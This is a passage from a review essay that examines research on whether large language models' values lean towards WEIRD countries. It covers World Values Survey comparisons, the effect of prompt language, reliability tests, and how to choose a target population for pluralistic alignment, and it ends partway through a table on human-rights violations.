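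*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 144 WVS questions. The models stated percentages, so here too they were estimating other people's opinions. On OpinionQA's score, where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-5 had the highest average over 66 countries and regions, at 0.862. DeepSeek-R1's scores ranged from 0.897 for the United States to 0.786 for Egypt, with Chile at 0.895 and Myanmar at 0.788. Across the eight models, the best-matched countries were generally the United States, Canada, Chile, Slovakia, Mongolia and Thailand, half of which are hard to call WEIRD.

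The most recent of these studies looks at advice instead of survey answers. Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or to leave ageing parents for a job abroad. The users came from ten countries. For nine of them, each dilemma appeared in the local language, in the local language with a sentence naming the country, and in English with that sentence. The United States served as the baseline, with the dilemmas in English and no country named. Two other language models scored all 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

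Jeripity Venkata subtracted an anchor from each score, meant to represent local opinion on a related WVS question. The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the anchors. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85, and was 0.82 for India. Only Japan's gap was reversed, at −0.43, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded.

These gaps are less reliable than they appear. Several anchors are exactly 1.00 or 5.00, the ends of the answer scale. The paper describes these as national averages, but that would require everyone in the country to have given the same extreme answer. Some question numbers also appear to be mislabelled. The audit uses Q45 for attitudes to divorce and Q71 for deference to authority, but in the wave 7 questionnaire Q45 is about greater respect for authority and Q71 is about confidence in the government. Japan's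 anchor is 5.00, the highest possible score, on four of the ten dilemmas, so no advice on those dilemmas could have scored as more individualist than Japanese opinion.

The advice scores don't depend on the anchors. Averaged over the three versions of the prompt, they were 3.0 for India, 3.7 for Japan, 3.9 for Nigeria and 4.2 for Germany. The models adapted their advice to the user's country, most of all for Indians. They gave Japanese users slightly more collectivist advice than Nigerian users, which is odd because Japan is one of the world's most secular societies and Nigeria one of its most religious. This fits the stereotype explanation, but the scoring prompt told the two judges where each user came from, so the pattern could partly reflect the judges' own stereotypes.

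### Does asking in another language help?

Durmus and colleagues found that translation didn't help, while Liu and colleagues found that it helped in over 82% of their comparisons, which covered eight models and ten countries. The results differ partly because Durmus and colleagues checked whether the speakers' country became the most similar one, and Liu and colleagues checked only whether the score for that country went up.

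Both can happen at once. For China, the average score of the eight models rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 0.817 to 0.850, which is still well below its 0.897 for the United States in English. But GPT-5's score for Germany fell slightly, from 0.883 in English to 0.880 in German. Liu and colleagues also used newer models than the other study, along with stated distributions and the WVS's own translated questionnaires, and these differences favour their result.

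Combining methods helped more. For China, telling the models in English to answer as Chinese people gave an average of 0.836, and doing the same in Chinese gave 0.859. Adding five real Chinese answer distributions as examples raised the average to 0.877. Prompting in Spanish was less useful because many countries share the language, and the researchers suggest it may have pulled the answers towards an average of the Spanish-speaking world.

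Models' answers can vary with the language without matching the differences between countries. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared one model's moral judgements in several languages with WVS and European Values Study data. The judgements changed with the language but did not preserve the moral differences between nations. *Clash of Languages* (2026) grouped languages by how the models' political neutral point shifted between topics, then compared the groups with Huntington's civilisations. On an index where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance, the median over 330 reasonable ways of doing the analysis was 0.03.

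In the audit of personal advice, the models didn't shift in a common direction either. When the country was already named, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, while GPT-5.4's didn't change significantly. Writing in Korean may therefore change the advice a user in Seoul gets, but it doesn't reliably bring that advice closer to Korean values.

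### The nearest country can still be far away

Ranking countries by their similarity to a model always puts one first, even if the model resembles none of them. Suppose that on two axes the United States is at (2, 0), Egypt is at (−2, 0), and a model is at (2, 5). The model is closer to the United States (5 units) than to Egypt (6.4 units). But the two countries are only 4 units apart, so the model is farther from the United States than Egypt is.

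Atari and colleagues found something similar in their data. They reduced the 262 variables to fewer components, each combining questions whose answers vary together. The model was near the WEIRD countries on the two components that explained the most variation, but it was an outlier among all the nations on the third and fourth. The researchers therefore describe the model as unlike any human population but most similar to WEIRD ones.

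Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, reached a stronger version of this conclusion with 106 models. They sent each model 150,000 queries across 625 scenarios and converted the replies into scores on the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, tradition and self-direction. They also scored about 95,000 WVS respondents on these values. They then compared groups using a form of Wasserstein distance that accounts for both the average and the spread of each group's scores. The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most of the models were farther than that from even their closest country. For the models, about 92% of the squared distance came from differences in averages and the rest from differences in spread.

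The human and model answers aren't directly comparable, because people answered a survey interviewer while the models responded to invented situations, many of which put them under social or economic pressure. If models tend to agree with whatever statement they see, as they do on many psychological questionnaires, that alone could shift their averages away from every country's. I would expect identical questions to give smaller distances, but it is hard to say how much smaller.

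Liu and colleagues averaged the human answers from all the countries and scored this average against each country as if it were another model, using identical questions. Aya-23, GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 did worse than the average on every country, including the United States, which was among the countries they matched best. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the average on the United States, better on a few developed countries such as Canada, and worse on most others. It scored high on Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, but the average scored higher. Those countries are easy to match because their answers are close to the average.

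By comparison, GPT-4o and Finland look like a real match in Tao and colleagues' study, with a distance of 0.20, but that distance is based only on average answers to ten questions.

| Study | Models | Questions | How the answers were read | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durmus and colleagues | One Anthropic model | 2,556 from Pew and the WVS | Option probabilities | 1 minus Jensen–Shannon distance | Nearest to the US, Canada, Australia, parts of Europe and South America |
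| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Instruct | 47 from the WVS | Option probabilities | Wasserstein distance | Nearer to rich and Western countries; East Asia and Russia also matched fairly well |
| Atari and colleagues | One OpenAI GPT model | 262 WVS variables | 1,000 written answers per question | Clustering; correlation of average answers | Nearest to the US and Uruguay, but an outlier |
| Tao and colleagues | Five OpenAI models | Ten from the cultural map | Written answers to ten prompt wordings | Distance on the map | Nearest to Protestant Europe and English-speaking countries |
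| Liu and colleagues (2025) | Eight, from five developers | 144 from the WVS | Stated distributions | OpinionQA score | Best matches include the US, Canada, Chile and Mongolia; most countries matched worse than by the world average |
| Jeripity Venkata | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ten dilemmas | Advice scored by two models | Gap from a WVS anchor | More individualist than the anchors, except for Japan |
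| Zhang and colleagues | 106 | 625 scenarios | 150,000 queries per model | Wasserstein distance over ten values | Most are farther from every country than any two countries are from each other |

### Does the tilt hold on every topic?

Atari and colleagues repeated their analysis on six sets of WVS questions, including trust, happiness and economic values. The pattern was similar each time, and the model was especially close to WEIRD populations on political attitudes.

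On the cultural map, all five OpenAI models leaned towards self-expression values, but their positions on the axis from traditional to secular values varied with no trend over time. Tao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o as more secular, GPT-3 and GPT-4 as close to the global average, and GPT-4-turbo as more traditional. That description of GPT-4-turbo is hard to reconcile with their own distances, which place it very close to the Netherlands.

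In the audit of personal advice, the gap was widest on marriage and women's careers. It was slightly negative, at −0.26, for a user who wanted to challenge a manager's bad decision, because the models tended to recommend caution. The audit uses the same anchors for this dilemma as for two others, about questioning a doctor and about leaving a degree course that one's parents chose. Both of those had positive gaps, so the difference must come from the advice, not the anchors. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models learned workplace deference from management guides and similar texts. This is only a plausible guess, because the audit includes just one dilemma about a manager.

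An average over all subjects can therefore misrepresent a model's answers on a particular subject, as OpinionQA's exception for religion also shows.

### Models built in China and the Gulf

If a model's values simply followed its developer's country, Chinese models should be closer to China than American ones are. On the WVS, Liu and colleagues found no sign of this. These are the scores for China when nobody named a country:

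| Model | Developer's country | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 0.835 | 0.860 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | China | 0.827 | 0.844 |
| Llama 3 70B | United States | 0.824 | 0.831 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 0.817 | 0.850 |
| GPT-4 | United States | 0.815 | 0.853 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 0.795 | 0.847 |

GPT-5 was closest to Chinese opinion in both languages. It also had the highest average over all countries, so this probably reflects general skill at estimating opinions rather than a particular affinity with China.

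The models in Zhang and colleagues' study don't divide by country either. The study sorted the WVS respondents into five types and matched each model to the type it resembled most. DeepSeek's chat model and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched the same type as most of OpenAI's models. People of this type value stimulation, power and self-direction, and they make up about a tenth of the respondents. Doubao 1.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, matched a different type, the same one as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of how Chinese and American models translate official Chinese texts, cites earlier work that found models grouped more by how their developers had aligned them than by nationality.

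On politics, however, models differ by region of origin. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and judged how favourable each description was. Models from Arabic countries, China, Russia and the West differed in whom they portrayed positively. Chinese models aimed at an international market also differed from those aimed at a domestic one. *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) likewise found distinct cultural perspectives in ChatGPT and ErnieBot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. A developer can thus shape how a model talks about political figures without changing its answers on divorce or trust.

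There is little evidence on Gulf models. In a 2024 test at Georgia Tech, models completed culturally specific sentences in Arabic. According to VentureBeat's *large language models exhibit significant western cultural bias study finds*, JAIS-Chat, an Arabic-focused model developed in Abu Dhabi, often filled them with Western names and things, as GPT-4 did. The test covered sentence completion rather than value questions, so it remains unclear whether a Gulf model's answers to value questions resemble those of people in the Gulf.

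### What could cause the tilt

Researchers most often blame the models' resemblance to WEIRD populations on their mostly English training text, which Atari and colleagues summarise as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites an analysis of more than 1,800 training data sets. Most came from Europe and North America, followed by East Asia, and creators in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2%.

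Three of the four models with published distances on the cultural map were closest to Finland, the Netherlands or Sweden, and Uruguay, Chile and Mongolia also match well in the broader comparisons. English training text surely contributes to this pattern, but if it were the main cause, the models should be closest to English-speaking countries. The South American matches are particularly hard to explain by who creates the data.

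A related explanation is that the training text comes from people who are online. *Implicit bias in digital health* found that models represented the health attitudes of internet users more faithfully than those of other people, and did better for countries with high internet use and for educated and richer groups. Qi and colleagues found that the number of internet users in a country had no relation to how well GPT-3.5 Instruct matched it. If it had, China and India would be at the top. The share of the population online didn't explain the advantage of rich or Western countries either. A rating of internet freedom explained part of both advantages, including roughly a quarter of the one for rich countries.

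The last result is plausible because people in freer countries may write more openly about what they think. But free internet access correlates with many other national traits, and a statistical analysis of 64 countries can't isolate its effect. Russia and China also don't have free internet access, yet they belong to a group that the model matched well.

The people who rate a model's replies may also influence whose opinions it resembles. For Anthropic's model, these raters were mainly North Americans. Durmus and colleagues compared versions of the model with different amounts of training on human feedback, and were surprised to find that the amount had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. This is the best evidence available on raters, though it comes from one developer and a short footnote.

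Tao and colleagues suspect that human feedback made GPT-3.5-turbo more secular than GPT-3. Their comparison is weak evidence for this because their version of GPT-3 was text-davinci-002, which Santurkar and colleagues count among the models already trained with feedback. OpenAI also changed much else between the two models.

Zhang and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions in several families. Post-training always moved the centre of a model's values, but the direction depended on the family. It moved Qwen models almost straight towards the human average and an early Llama model in a quite different direction. So post-training can change a model's values a great deal without consistently making them more Western.

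Developers also write principles for their models to follow. Some of the principles for Durmus and colleagues' model encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, which evidently didn't remove the tilt. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Anthropic's principles make Claude favour personal autonomy. But GPT-5.4's advice was just as individualist as Claude's, with average gaps of 0.92 and 0.89, so Anthropic's principles can't be the whole explanation unless OpenAI's guidelines have the same effect.

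The studies mostly leave aside another, less cultural explanation, which is that developers want assistants to be tolerant, trusting and reluctant to condemn anyone. A respondent with these traits scores high on self-expression and ends up near Sweden on the cultural map. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that training favours the most positively framed human values over the most typical ones. This would explain why American and Chinese models look alike, why models lean more consistently towards self-expression than towards secular values, and why models can be outliers yet still be closest to WEIRD populations.

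To separate these causes, researchers would need models that differ in only one respect, such as the language of the training text or the nationality of the raters. They would also have to compare all the models with the same countries, using the same measure. Durmus and colleagues' comparison of different amounts of feedback comes closest to this design.

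## Testing whether a WEIRD result is real

Before looking for the cause of a WEIRD tilt, researchers need to know whether it persists when the wording changes, the test is repeated or different questions are used. Several studies since 2025 have tested this. The general tilt has mostly persisted, but the exact positions of individual models have shifted.

### How much of a map position is noise

Nguyen and Ahmad asked twelve models the ten questions behind the cultural map. Three were commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6), and nine were open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The open-weight models included four from China and AceGPT-7B, whose developers trained it further on Arabic text. The researchers asked all the questions in English and used the models' written answers rather than probabilities.

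The researchers varied the instruction before each question. They used ten wordings, such as "You are a typical person" and "You are a world citizen", each in three tones, for a total of 30 prompts. The standard tone was neutral, the friendly one included an invitation to share honest thoughts, and the combative one included a demand for a direct answer. The researchers also repeated one prompt ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the software's random choices.

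The table gives each model's average position in the standard tone. The last column counts the questions where noise exceeded signal, as measured by the ratio explained below.

| Model | Survival to self-expression | Traditional to secular | Questions with more noise than signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
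| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | – | – | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT-7B | – | – | 4 of 9 |

All ten models that had a position on the map were in its self-expression half. They were also on the self-expression side of the average country, which the coordinate formula places at (0.38, −0.01). On the other axis, six models were more secular than the average country and four were more traditional, so the only tilt all ten share is towards self-expression.

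Llama3.1-8B and AceGPT-7B have no position because they refused some of the questions. Llama refused to judge homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT refused the question about national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that such questions separate cultures best, and that safety training is most likely to make models avoid them. To illustrate, they assigned AceGPT a middle answer on national pride, which placed it near East Asian and Eastern European countries, with no Arab country nearby.

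To measure reliability, they computed a noise-to-signal ratio for each model $m$ and question $q$:

$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the model's answers over the ten repeats, and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation over the 30 prompts. The signal, $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$, is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers. For Mistral-7B on abortion, the three figures are 0.70, 1.57 and 1.46, so the ratio is 1.56.

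After refusals were excluded, 117 valid model-question pairs remained. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of them (42%) and exceeded 2 for 14. Abortion was the least reliable question, with a median ratio of 1.38, while the median for the autonomy index was 0. GPT-4o did much worse than GPT-4o-mini, although both are OpenAI models tested with the same procedure.

Changing only the tone moved Qwen2.5-3B by 0.1 map units but Mistral-7B by 2.4. The larger shift is about the same as GPT-4o's average distance from all countries in Tao and colleagues' study. If a change of tone can move a model that far, identifying its nearest country is not very informative.

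Small changes to a question's wording can matter as much. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT often refused to answer the survey's original question, "How important is God in your life?" The paraphrase made this the noisiest of the ten questions, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they restored the original wording, the median fell to 0.95.

### What the ratio measures

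The signal in this ratio is the spread between models, so a high ratio means that the question doesn't reliably distinguish the models. A tilt that they all share can still be real. Suppose twelve models average about 9 out of 10 on whether homosexuality is justifiable, with a spread of 0.3 between them, and each varies by 0.5 from prompt to prompt. The ratio is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, which is well over the threshold. But if the average country scores 4, every model is about 5 points above it, which is ten times the variation between prompts.

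In their actual answers to that question, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B always gave the extreme score of 10 when they answered, whatever the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under 25 of the 29 other prompts, but its answers had a standard deviation of only 1.23 points. Nguyen and Ahmad call these changes "sign flips", which is too strong because they count any different number as a flip.

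Comparing the noise with the differences between countries would be more useful for the WEIRD question. If a model is 1 unit closer to Sweden than to Jordan, and a new prompt typically changes that difference by 0.3, the tilt toward Sweden is real regardless of the other eleven models' results. The published ratio also depends on the choice of models, because adding one unusual model increases the signal and lowers every other model's ratio.

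Adding the two kinds of noise makes the test stricter. If both are 0.6 and the signal is 1, the sum gives a noise-to-signal ratio of 1.2. Independent errors partly cancel out, so statisticians usually combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives 0.85. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as an upper limit. Applying the square-root formula to their published figures puts 37 pairs over the threshold instead of 49.

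The researchers also queried OpenAI's models at the default temperature throughout, so the variation between prompts already includes some random sampling. Adding $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ counts that sampling twice and overstates the noise. For Claude, the researchers had no seed to vary, so its repeats all gave identical answers and its real noise is probably higher than reported.

The ratio describes a single run with a single prompt. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise. If 30 independent prompts have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error of their mean is only 0.11. But the 30 prompts here aren't fully independent, because ten of them share each tone. The friendly and combative tones both moved the models, on average, towards self-expression and secular values, and adding more friendly prompts wouldn't average out that shift.

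Reading the answer probabilities directly removes the sampling noise but not the sensitivity to wording. In these data, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ alone exceeds the signal on roughly one pair in eight. Using probabilities might also reduce that share, because a written answer can exaggerate a small change. Suppose a model assigns 51% to the answer 5 and 49% to the answer 8, and always writes the most likely number. A prompt that swaps the two percentages changes its written answer from 5 to 8, but moves the mean of its distribution only from 6.47 to 6.53.

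### Stability, extrapolation and steering

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) used five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, to test three assumptions that cultural comparisons depend on. The first is stability, which means that a model should give much the same answers when only the format changes. They took 180 questions with four-point scales from GlobalOpinionQA, reversed the scales, and asked for either a number or the full text of the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the comparison.

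They also tested preferences that the models didn't state outright. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters into pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The models then rated the letters as recruiters might. When the models were asked to give reasons before rating, their preference between long-term and short-term orientation changed by 0.770, but their preference on power distance changed by only 0.015. The role a model played (hiring manager, applicant or career coach) also affected the results for some dimensions. So a researcher who finds instability on one dimension can't assume it on another.

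The second assumption is that similarity on a few topics predicts similarity on others. Each model answered Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 13 countries. Khan and colleagues grouped the 65 countries by all six dimensions, then by every smaller combination, and checked how well the groupings agreed. With only one or two dimensions, agreement was close to chance. As they added more dimensions, it rose above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement.

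The same rise appeared in the human data, so it is as much a fact about cultures as about models. Some of it is also automatic, because five of the six dimensions already contain most of the information used for the full grouping. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer a model's general culture from a two-axis map.

The third assumption is that prompts can make a model answer like people from a given country. Khan and colleagues tested a prompt from earlier research and one that software had optimised using examples of real answers. For each prompt, they divided the average distance between models and people by the average distance between people of different countries. The ratio was 6.14 for the earlier prompt and 1.94 for the optimised one, so they conclude that people from other countries are better stand-ins for a country's people than the models are.

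That conclusion needs some care because GlobalOpinionQA contains only national figures, so the human answers in the comparison are presumably averages, while each model gives one answer. If two countries' averages typically differ by 0.16 on a question (0.114 × √2), and individuals differ from their own country's average by about 0.3, an ordinary citizen would also get a ratio of about 2. The ratio of 6.14 is harder to explain because it would put the models almost a full scale length away from people on nearly every question, much further than random answers would be. An error in coding the answers may have contributed.

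Other recent tests of steering are also discouraging. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), four models predicted individuals' WVS answers 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points less accurately than a simple baseline that used the respondents' demographic traits. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that models playing a country's citizens moved only part of the way towards that country on the cultural map. In Durmus and colleagues' Russian example, the model overshot instead, so the direction of the error isn't predictable.

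Khan and colleagues warn that results can depend on the answer format. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries with a four-point scale and again found a hierarchy. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. The forced choices may still reveal a weak preference, just as a person who calls two cakes equally good may still always pick the same one. But a study that reports only the forced choices makes that preference look much stronger than it is.

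### Stable rankings with unstable scores

A model's score can move while its rank among other models stays the same. GYROval, Didenko and colleagues' benchmark of two-option scenarios, tests for this. A model's score on each axis is the share of its answers that fall at one end, such as self-expression. The researchers varied the role and the topic for all 20 models, and gave 11 of them a Russian translation and a second temperature as well. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's $W$, which for $k$ conditions and $n$ models without ties is

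$$W = \frac{12 \sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{k^2(n^3 - n)}$$

$R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks over the conditions, and $\bar{R}$ is the average of these sums. $W$ is 1 if the models rank in the same order in every condition and 0 if the rankings don't agree at all. Suppose three models score 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 in English, and 0.62, 0.71 and 0.83 in Russian. Their rank sums are 2, 4 and 6, so $W$ is 1, even though every score is more than 0.2 higher in Russian.

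Didenko and colleagues found roughly this pattern. The models largely kept their order across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even when scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. Nguyen and Ahmad often could not tell models apart, but they looked at one question at a time, while GYROval averages over many scenarios and at least 30 runs of each, which removes much of the noise.

A stable ranking supports the claim that one model leans further towards self-expression than another. But whether a model resembles Swedes depends on its absolute score, which changed between conditions. The rankings may also agree partly because the options always appear in the same order, which favours the same models in every condition.

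Even a stable questionnaire score may not carry over to other tasks. Didenko and colleagues cite STONIC, a study of 35 configurations of open-weight models, which compared questionnaire answers with free-text completions of everyday situations. The median rank correlation between the two within the same model was 0.04. They also cite Kovač and colleagues, who found that models' stated values correlated below 0.3 with their behaviour in a donation task.

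### Do models have a bias of their own?

*Machine Bias* (Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption, made so far, that models at least roughly resemble some human group. It found that models' answers to opinion polls had a strong bias and too little variety on each topic, and that the bias varied randomly from one topic to the next. On this view, critics are right to distrust simulated respondents, but they are mistaken that models consistently represent a particular social group. In the summary given by *Population Fidelity* (2026), the groups favoured vary arbitrarily across models and topics.

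If models have a WEIRD tilt, they should resemble mostly the same countries on questions about family, trust and politics. If Boelaert and colleagues are right, the closest country should vary by topic and by model, and the closest country overall would depend on the choice of questions.

Some evidence fits their view well. In OpinionQA, the group closest to the models varied by topic, and most of the models Zhang and colleagues tested gave answers far from those of every country. Answers from 11 of the 21 models they examined more closely also varied less than those of any national population. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' portrayals of different countries were nearly identical and close to the middle on almost every dimension.

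*Synthetic social data* (2025) offers weaker evidence. It compared models' answers with the human average in the WVS and found a significant difference in 94.4% of 90 comparisons. This can't decide between the two views, because a model that answered exactly like Swedes would also differ from the average of all countries. The study's more informative result is that even small or demographically skewed samples of people estimated the population's answers better than the models did.

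The models' errors have too much in common to be random, contrary to what Boelaert and colleagues argue. Nine of the 12 commercial models in Zhang and colleagues' main table, from four developers, were closest to the same type of person, though six of the nine are from OpenAI. The ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place also leaned in the same direction. Vicario and colleagues found that their multilingual model's moral judgements agreed best with those of people in WEIRD countries.

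The strongest counter-evidence comes from a different survey, the latest European Social Survey, which had 50,116 respondents from 29 European countries and Israel. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put 47 of its questions, 20 times each, to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. They compared each model's most frequent answers with every respondent's answers, using only the questions that all ten models answered. They scored each match on a scale where 1 means full agreement.

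The models agreed more with people who were richer, more educated and less religious. The pattern was similar across models, so it is unlikely to come from a bias that varies randomly between them. Relative to the average, Sweden had the highest score and Bulgaria the lowest, 0.09 below Sweden. Protestants scored 0.05 above Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, and people comfortable with their income scored 0.04 above those in the greatest financial difficulty. Reweighting the countries to have the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and other traits barely changed the differences between them.

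These gaps are small. The average score was about 0.64, so the tilt towards Swedes is minor compared with the models' disagreement with nearly everyone, though two random Europeans would not agree perfectly either. The size of the tilt also depended on the questions. For most models, a respondent's country explained much less of the agreement on the 21 questions about basic personal values than on the full set. Wightman and colleagues suspect that questions about gender equality and same-sex couples explain some of the differences between groups, because most models either refuse to answer them or answer in favour of equal rights.

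The two views therefore conflict less than they seem to. A model's answers can differ greatly from human opinion on each topic, in directions that are hard to predict, and still have a small WEIRD tilt that appears when a study averages over many topics. That would explain why large surveys keep finding the tilt while the countries closest to models' answers keep changing.

### The order of the tests

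A researcher can check a new WEIRD result with seven tests. The tests that take the least work come first, and their results show whether the later ones are worth running. For instance, if the model puts only 5% of its probability on the option letters, comparing their shares with data from 60 countries makes little sense.

With a fixed budget, varying the prompt is more useful than repeating it. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which increasing the repeats from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the plan in advance, since anyone who tries enough wordings and measures will find a combination that supports the expected answer.

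| Test | What to do | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Option mass | Record the total probability of the valid answers for each question | The shares describe replies that the model would rarely give; change the prompt or drop the question |
| 2. Option order | Reorder the options and report the letter bias | The distribution partly reflects labels or positions, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found |
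| 3. Wording | Use several personas and tones, but keep the survey's own question | The model has a region on the map, not a point, and perhaps no identifiable nearest country |
| 4. Uniform baseline | Score an even distribution against the same countries | The ranking may show which populations are divided, not which ones share the model's opinions |
| 5. Written answer | Let the model reply freely, and count refusals separately | The result applies to the letter format but not to what users read |
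| 6. Second measure | Repeat the ranking with another suitable distance | The nearest country depends on how the measure treats near misses |
| 7. Held-out items | Rank the countries on some topics, then check the ranking on others | The likeness is specific to a topic, as Boelaert and colleagues would expect |

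## Choosing a target population and moving a model towards it

Even if a model's WEIRD tilt passes all seven tests, whether the tilt is a fault depends on which population the model should resemble, and developers can't correct it without choosing that population.

### Four possible targets

A developer could aim to match the answers of one country, the whole world, the user's own group, or no particular population. Matching one country makes sense for a product sold only there. A global assistant matched to one country would have the same problem as a WEIRD one, except that it would favour a different country's values.

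A world target sounds fairer, but it is an average, and someone has to choose the weights. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write such an average as

$$P_H(y \mid x) = \sum_g w_g\, P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where $P_H(y \mid x, g)$ is the share of group $g$ that gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $w_g$ is the group's weight. If the weights follow population, India and China make up about a third of the target. If every country counts equally, Cyprus matters as much as India. A model can also match the average and be wrong about everyone in it. In their example, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large one choose option A. A model that reverses the two figures still gets the overall 50% exactly right, but its total variation distance from each group is 0.6.

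Matching the user's own group avoids the averaging, but it requires knowing or guessing which group that is. Narrower groups also contain fewer survey respondents, so the target becomes less certain.

The remaining possibility is to match no population, and it is less empty than it sounds. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can do justice to disagreement, and only one of them involves matching percentages. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them with the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets:

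- Distributional pluralism: if 50% of residents want many more such streets, 30% want more with exemptions and 20% want no change, the model gives these answers in the same proportions.
- Steerable pluralism: told to put people with limited mobility first, the model answers consistently with that priority.
- Overton pluralism: the model sets out all the reasonable positions in one reply. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

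Option-letter probabilities can test distributional pluralism and, when the prompt names a group, steerable pluralism. They can't test Overton pluralism, because a model might write a balanced account of the views on abortion and still put 95% of its probability on one letter when it has to choose. Research has mostly studied the kinds of pluralism that are easy to measure. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by the kind of pluralism and the population they studied. Some papers covered several combinations, which gave 38 entries, and only four of these concern Overton pluralism.

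### Is a match with a survey worth having?

Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with survey data to find out whose opinions the models reflect. Sorensen and colleagues argue that developers should often try to make the two match more closely. Their strongest examples are uses where a model stands in for people, such as testing a questionnaire before sending it to real respondents.

The case is much weaker for a general assistant. Sorensen and colleagues themselves ask who ChatGPT's target population would be, and they point out that a model that matches a population repeats its harmful opinions as often as its members hold them. A user also receives one answer, not a distribution. About 31% of Americans call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. A model that matched them perfectly would give that answer to a random three in ten or so of the Americans who asked,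 and it is hard to see whom this would help.

Leaving the default alone also has drawbacks. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that models give opinionated advice and that this advice affects what users think. If most assistants lean the same way, they push people with other values in the same direction. A model that can't be steered away from one outlook is also of little use to people who don't share it. These are reasons to want a model that adapts or presents several views, but they don't require its letter probabilities to match anyone's survey answers.

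### Are less WEIRD models worse on human rights?

Moving a model away from WEIRD values might also move it away from values that most developers want to keep. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested this on five models that are now old. They asked each model World Values Survey questions many times, counted its answers, and ranked the surveyed countries by Jensen–Shannon similarity to the model. They then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare that ranking with the countries' rankings on each of the five WEIRD traits. The correlation is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of countries and 0 if they are unrelated.

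For the second part, three language models judged by majority vote whether each answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

| Model | Western | Educated | Industrialised | Rich | Democratic | Answers judged to violate the Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
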